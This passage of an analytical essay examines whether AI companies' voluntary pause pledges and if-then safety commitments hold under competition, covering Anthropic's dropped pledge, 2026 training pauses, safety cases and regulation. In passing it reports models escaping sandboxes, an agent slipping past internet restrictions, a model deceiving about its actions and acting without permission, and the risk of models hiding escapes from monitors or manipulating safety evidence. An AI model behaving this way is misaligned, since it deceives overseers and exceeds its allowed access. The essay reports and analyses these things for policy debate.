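| Measurement | The staff's general impression | A fixed set of tasks with a pass mark |
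| Action | "Take appropriate steps" | Stop training larger models until outside testers fail to break in |
| Judge | The executive whose product is waiting | Someone who gains nothing from a release |
| Cost of breaking the rule | An awkward blog post | The loss of a deposit or a licence |

AI companies left the last two parts unfinished from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies. All three companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and they could revise their policies as they learned more.

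### When a promise becomes expensive

Suppose a laboratory promises to pause if a model passes a hacking test. It values the accidents a pause would prevent at 20 units and expects to lose 10 units in sales, so keeping the promise would leave it 10 units better off. By the time a model passes the test, two rivals have caught up, and the laboratory would lose 30 units in sales by pausing. A pause would now leave it 10 units worse off, so it will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 10 units by breaking it.

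The penalty doesn't have to be certain to deter the laboratory. If a regulator has a one in four chance of catching it, a fine of 60 costs it 15 on average, which is enough to deter it, but a fine of 30 costs it only 7.5, and it keeps training.

A pause can be worthwhile overall even if the laboratory would gain only 20 from it and lose 30. The 20 counts only the laboratory's own losses from an accident, and if the pause is worth another 50 to everyone else, the net gain is 40. The figure of 30 may also be too high, because it comes from people who want to keep going, at the moment when they want it most.

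Competition can also reduce the benefit of a pause, because a rival may cause the accident that the pause would have prevented. If every rival has to pause too, the loss from pausing may fall back to about 10, and the laboratory can keep its promise without any penalty. Making the promise conditional on rivals pausing avoids the larger loss, but a single rival who refuses can then release everyone else from their promises.

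### Commitments outside AI

Psychologists have mostly studied if-then plans that people make for themselves, including those combined with mental contrasting. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that people with if-then plans did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals than people without them. This means a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than one without about 68% of the time.

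Later studies suggest that this effect size was near the top of the range. In 2024, Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague pooled 642 tests and found effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. In a field experiment published in 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues prompted employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu vaccine, and the vaccination rate rose by about four percentage points. In a similar 2018 experiment on gym visits with 877 people, Mariana Carrera and colleagues found no benefit from planning.

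Plans seem to help people who want to act but forget or let the moment pass. A laboratory whose model has just passed a hacking test is unlikely to forget that it promised to pause. It will instead regret the promise, as smokers often regret promising to quit.

In a 2010 study, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Smokers paid into it for six months and then took a urine test. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave the rest to charity. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group, and the effect was still present in a surprise test at twelve months.

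Only 11% accepted the offer, which is evidence that most people won't sign a strong commitment contract. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the success rate of those who accepted by about 27 percentage points. The contract had a clear sign, a chemical test, an independent judge and a real penalty, so this is good evidence that a strong commitment can change behaviour.

American bank supervisors let many weak savings banks stay open in the 1980s. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring supervisors to act when a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below set levels. They must normally take over the weakest banks within 90 days.

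The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in 2011. Every bank that went through this process during the financial crisis and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as those at failed banks that hadn't gone through it. Capital was a poor sign of trouble because it falls only after a bank has recognised its bad loans. Supervisors still credited the law with making closures more orderly and encouraging banks to raise capital.

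The banks had a legal duty tied to a precise number, which is more than any AI company had promised, and the action still came too late. An AI rule that takes effect only after a serious accident would also come too late.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company set capability levels, matched them with protections, and committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The original wording was a little softer than people remember. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

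On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either.
- It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, and they had moved slowly.
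- No company could provide the strongest protections alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Its statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

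This resembles the example in which the cost of a pause rises from 10 to 30. Anthropic kept its promise while the cost was manageable. In May 2025, unsure whether a model had reached the biological threshold, it applied the stricter protections anyway, at what it calls reasonable cost. It credits the old policy with making it build better filters for dangerous requests, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic is assessing itself here, but the filters exist, so the policy probably made some preparation happen sooner than it otherwise would have.

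The argument about competition has some merit, but Anthropic admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew its promise because it expected that keeping the promise would become too burdensome.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Such distrust would hurt other companies too, because a rival deciding whether to match a pause needs to believe the pause will last.

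Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens.

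He is right about the text, but that helps Anthropic less than it might seem. If the company could always drop the pledge, it was always a weak advance commitment, and anyone who relied on it was less safe than they thought.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, in which case it would delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is containing the risk and its own protections are worse. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it makes no promise about a close race against careless rivals, which it considers likely enough to prepare for.

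For its other work, Anthropic now sets public goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological-weapons filters. Nonbinding goals can evidently get work done, but it is harder for a company to stop a profitable model than to build a tool it already wants.

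### Signs that nobody can read

Anthropic has also changed one of its thresholds substantially. In October 2024, it decided that models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, at the level it had first considered, didn't need the stricter protections. It turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, because frequent testing had left too little time for better testing.

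These may have been sensible corrections, since a company that never changed its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned since 2023. But the people revising the thresholds also have a product to release, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they made a change because of new evidence or to allow the release.

The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to apply. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. That sounds very similar, though METR may not have measured the same thing. Anthropic decides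 whether its models have crossed the threshold, and even if they have, its promises to delay depend on where its competitors stand.

Sometimes a test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

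A laboratory that had promised to pause at 40 hours could not have told whether its model had reached that point, because a result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with a true figure of 17 or 60. If the true figure was 16 hours in May and doubled every four months, it would pass 40 in October, but no test would show it, so work would continue under the laboratory's if-then rule.

Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with practical biology, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A better rule would treat an inconclusive result as a sign of danger. The developer would then have to pause, or at least strengthen its protections, once its models became too capable for the test to measure, which would give it a reason to pay for a longer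 test beforehand.

### Pauses without a clear rule

AI companies did slow down in 2026, though seldom because a model had crossed a line they had drawn earlier.

In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI did this after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* adds a second reason, an early finding that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

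So the August pause had some connection to a written rule. But the finding was only preliminary, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited a more general commitment to intervene when abilities began to outpace safety. OpenAI wrote in a post, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that it had wanted "the time necessary to meet those standards". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework during the pause, so the standards were also changing.

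In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The pause seems to have been a reaction to the incident rather than the result of a threshold set in advance.

The same month, OpenAI abandoned the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said this was separate from the training pause, and Altman described it as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month earlier and hoped to build later models on the same base, so dropping this version was probably a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt in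 training.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and it helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

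| Decision | What prompted it | Link to an earlier written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies stricter protections, May 2025 | A model may have reached the biological threshold | Strong |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | A sandbox escape, and possible Critical hacking ability | Partial |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | An agent got past internet restrictions | None apparent |
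| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | Apparently an ordinary release decision |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | The company's own judgement | None apparent |

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The post does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's stock market filing disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

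Outsiders may be better able to tell in future whether a pause took place. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and other evaluators now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. They could check and, if they were free to, report what they found.

The delay didn't obviously hurt the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. If investors reward caution, a pause may cost less than executives fear. But this delay was only six weeks, and nobody knows how investors would react to a year-long one.

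Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use the model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, while 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50–75%. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by nearly half. A fixed wait therefore slows progress more as progress speeds up, even if nobody detects the acceleration. The rule's weakness, as Tech Trenches points out, is that it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

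### Making companies show that a model is safe

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success.) OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but called that an "aspirational north star", because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants and show new behaviour at each level of ability.

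OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It found fixed lists of protections too rigid, so its industry recommendations now call for each developer to make a strong argument that its models are safe.

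A safety case avoids the problem of the 40-hour rule, since a company that can't measure a danger can't show that the danger is small. But somebody still has to decide whether the safety case is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on its risk reports. The board and a separate trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

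A safety argument can look stronger than it is if it treats related failures as independent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of escaping its sandbox, and a monitoring system misses 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1%. But a model capable of escaping may also be capable of hiding it. If the monitor misses half of escapes, the chance is 5%. Anthropic warns of a deeper version of this problem, in which AI systems do much of the research behind the safety argument and could manipulate the evidence.

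On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove they have suitable protections whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, notes that they didn't explain who would enforce the requirement. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't fully capture improvements in reasoning.

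### What the law can add

The companies themselves now say voluntary promises aren't enough. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he wants legal limits on the pace of development. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving a federal standards centre the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted.

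In the example, a law can impose a fine that raises the loss from breaking the promise above 10. If the law also binds rivals, the loss from keeping the promise falls below 30. The law can also take the decision away from the executive whose product is waiting.

Illinois's SB 315 turns what a company might otherwise only promise into a legal duty. The effect of such a law depends on which promise it covers. Anthropic describes recent rules in California, New York and the European Union as requiring developers to write and publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company can comply with a duty to publish its plan even if the plan never obliges it to stop. The bank law went further, because Congress wrote the consequences into it and required regulators to set the capital levels that trigger them.

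### When a written rule makes people relax

A company's rule may most reassure planners outside the company. Suppose a ministry faces the 20% risk from the earlier budget model, and a laboratory's promise to pause would reduce it to 2% if kept. If the ministry is certain the laboratory will keep its promise, it should spend 4.6 units on its own defences. If the chance is only even, the risk is 11% and the ministry should spend 8.0. Spending 4.6 anyway would raise its expected total cost by about 5.6 units. If it did so while privately believing the odds were even, it would be complacent in the strict sense.

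Laboratory staff may likewise treat everything below the threshold as safe. One critic of if-then commitments asks, in *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem*, whether the idea is to "race to the brink" and hope to be able to stop there. A company could also measure itself against its competitors and conclude it is doing well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic encourages others to race towards a standard of safety he considers "woefully inadequate".

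People can also get used to danger signs as they arrive one at a time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020, under which companies would pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. The essay argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all of the rule's conditions, and that companies should therefore act as though they had agreed to it.

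This is a useful test, but it relies on hindsight. The essay lists signs that have since appeared, and people in 2020 might have chosen others. Some signs also turn out to matter less than they seemed to, as Anthropic concluded about its early threshold for models that copy themselves. Still, a company that keeps concluding that its old danger signs are harmless should be able to name a new one that would make it stop.

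No one has good measurements of how often written rules make people complacent. Anthropic says its old policy had the opposite effect, because staff had to finish the protections before they could launch a model. But those staff wanted the launch, whereas a ministry that reads the same policy has nothing to finish and can simply feel reassured.

A laboratory that has promised to stop training if a model passes a hacking test could test that promise with an unannounced drill. Whoever judges the hacking test would announce that a model had passed, and staff would have to stop the training run for a day. The laboratory would learn whether anyone had the authority to stop the run, how long stopping it took, and who asked for an exception.
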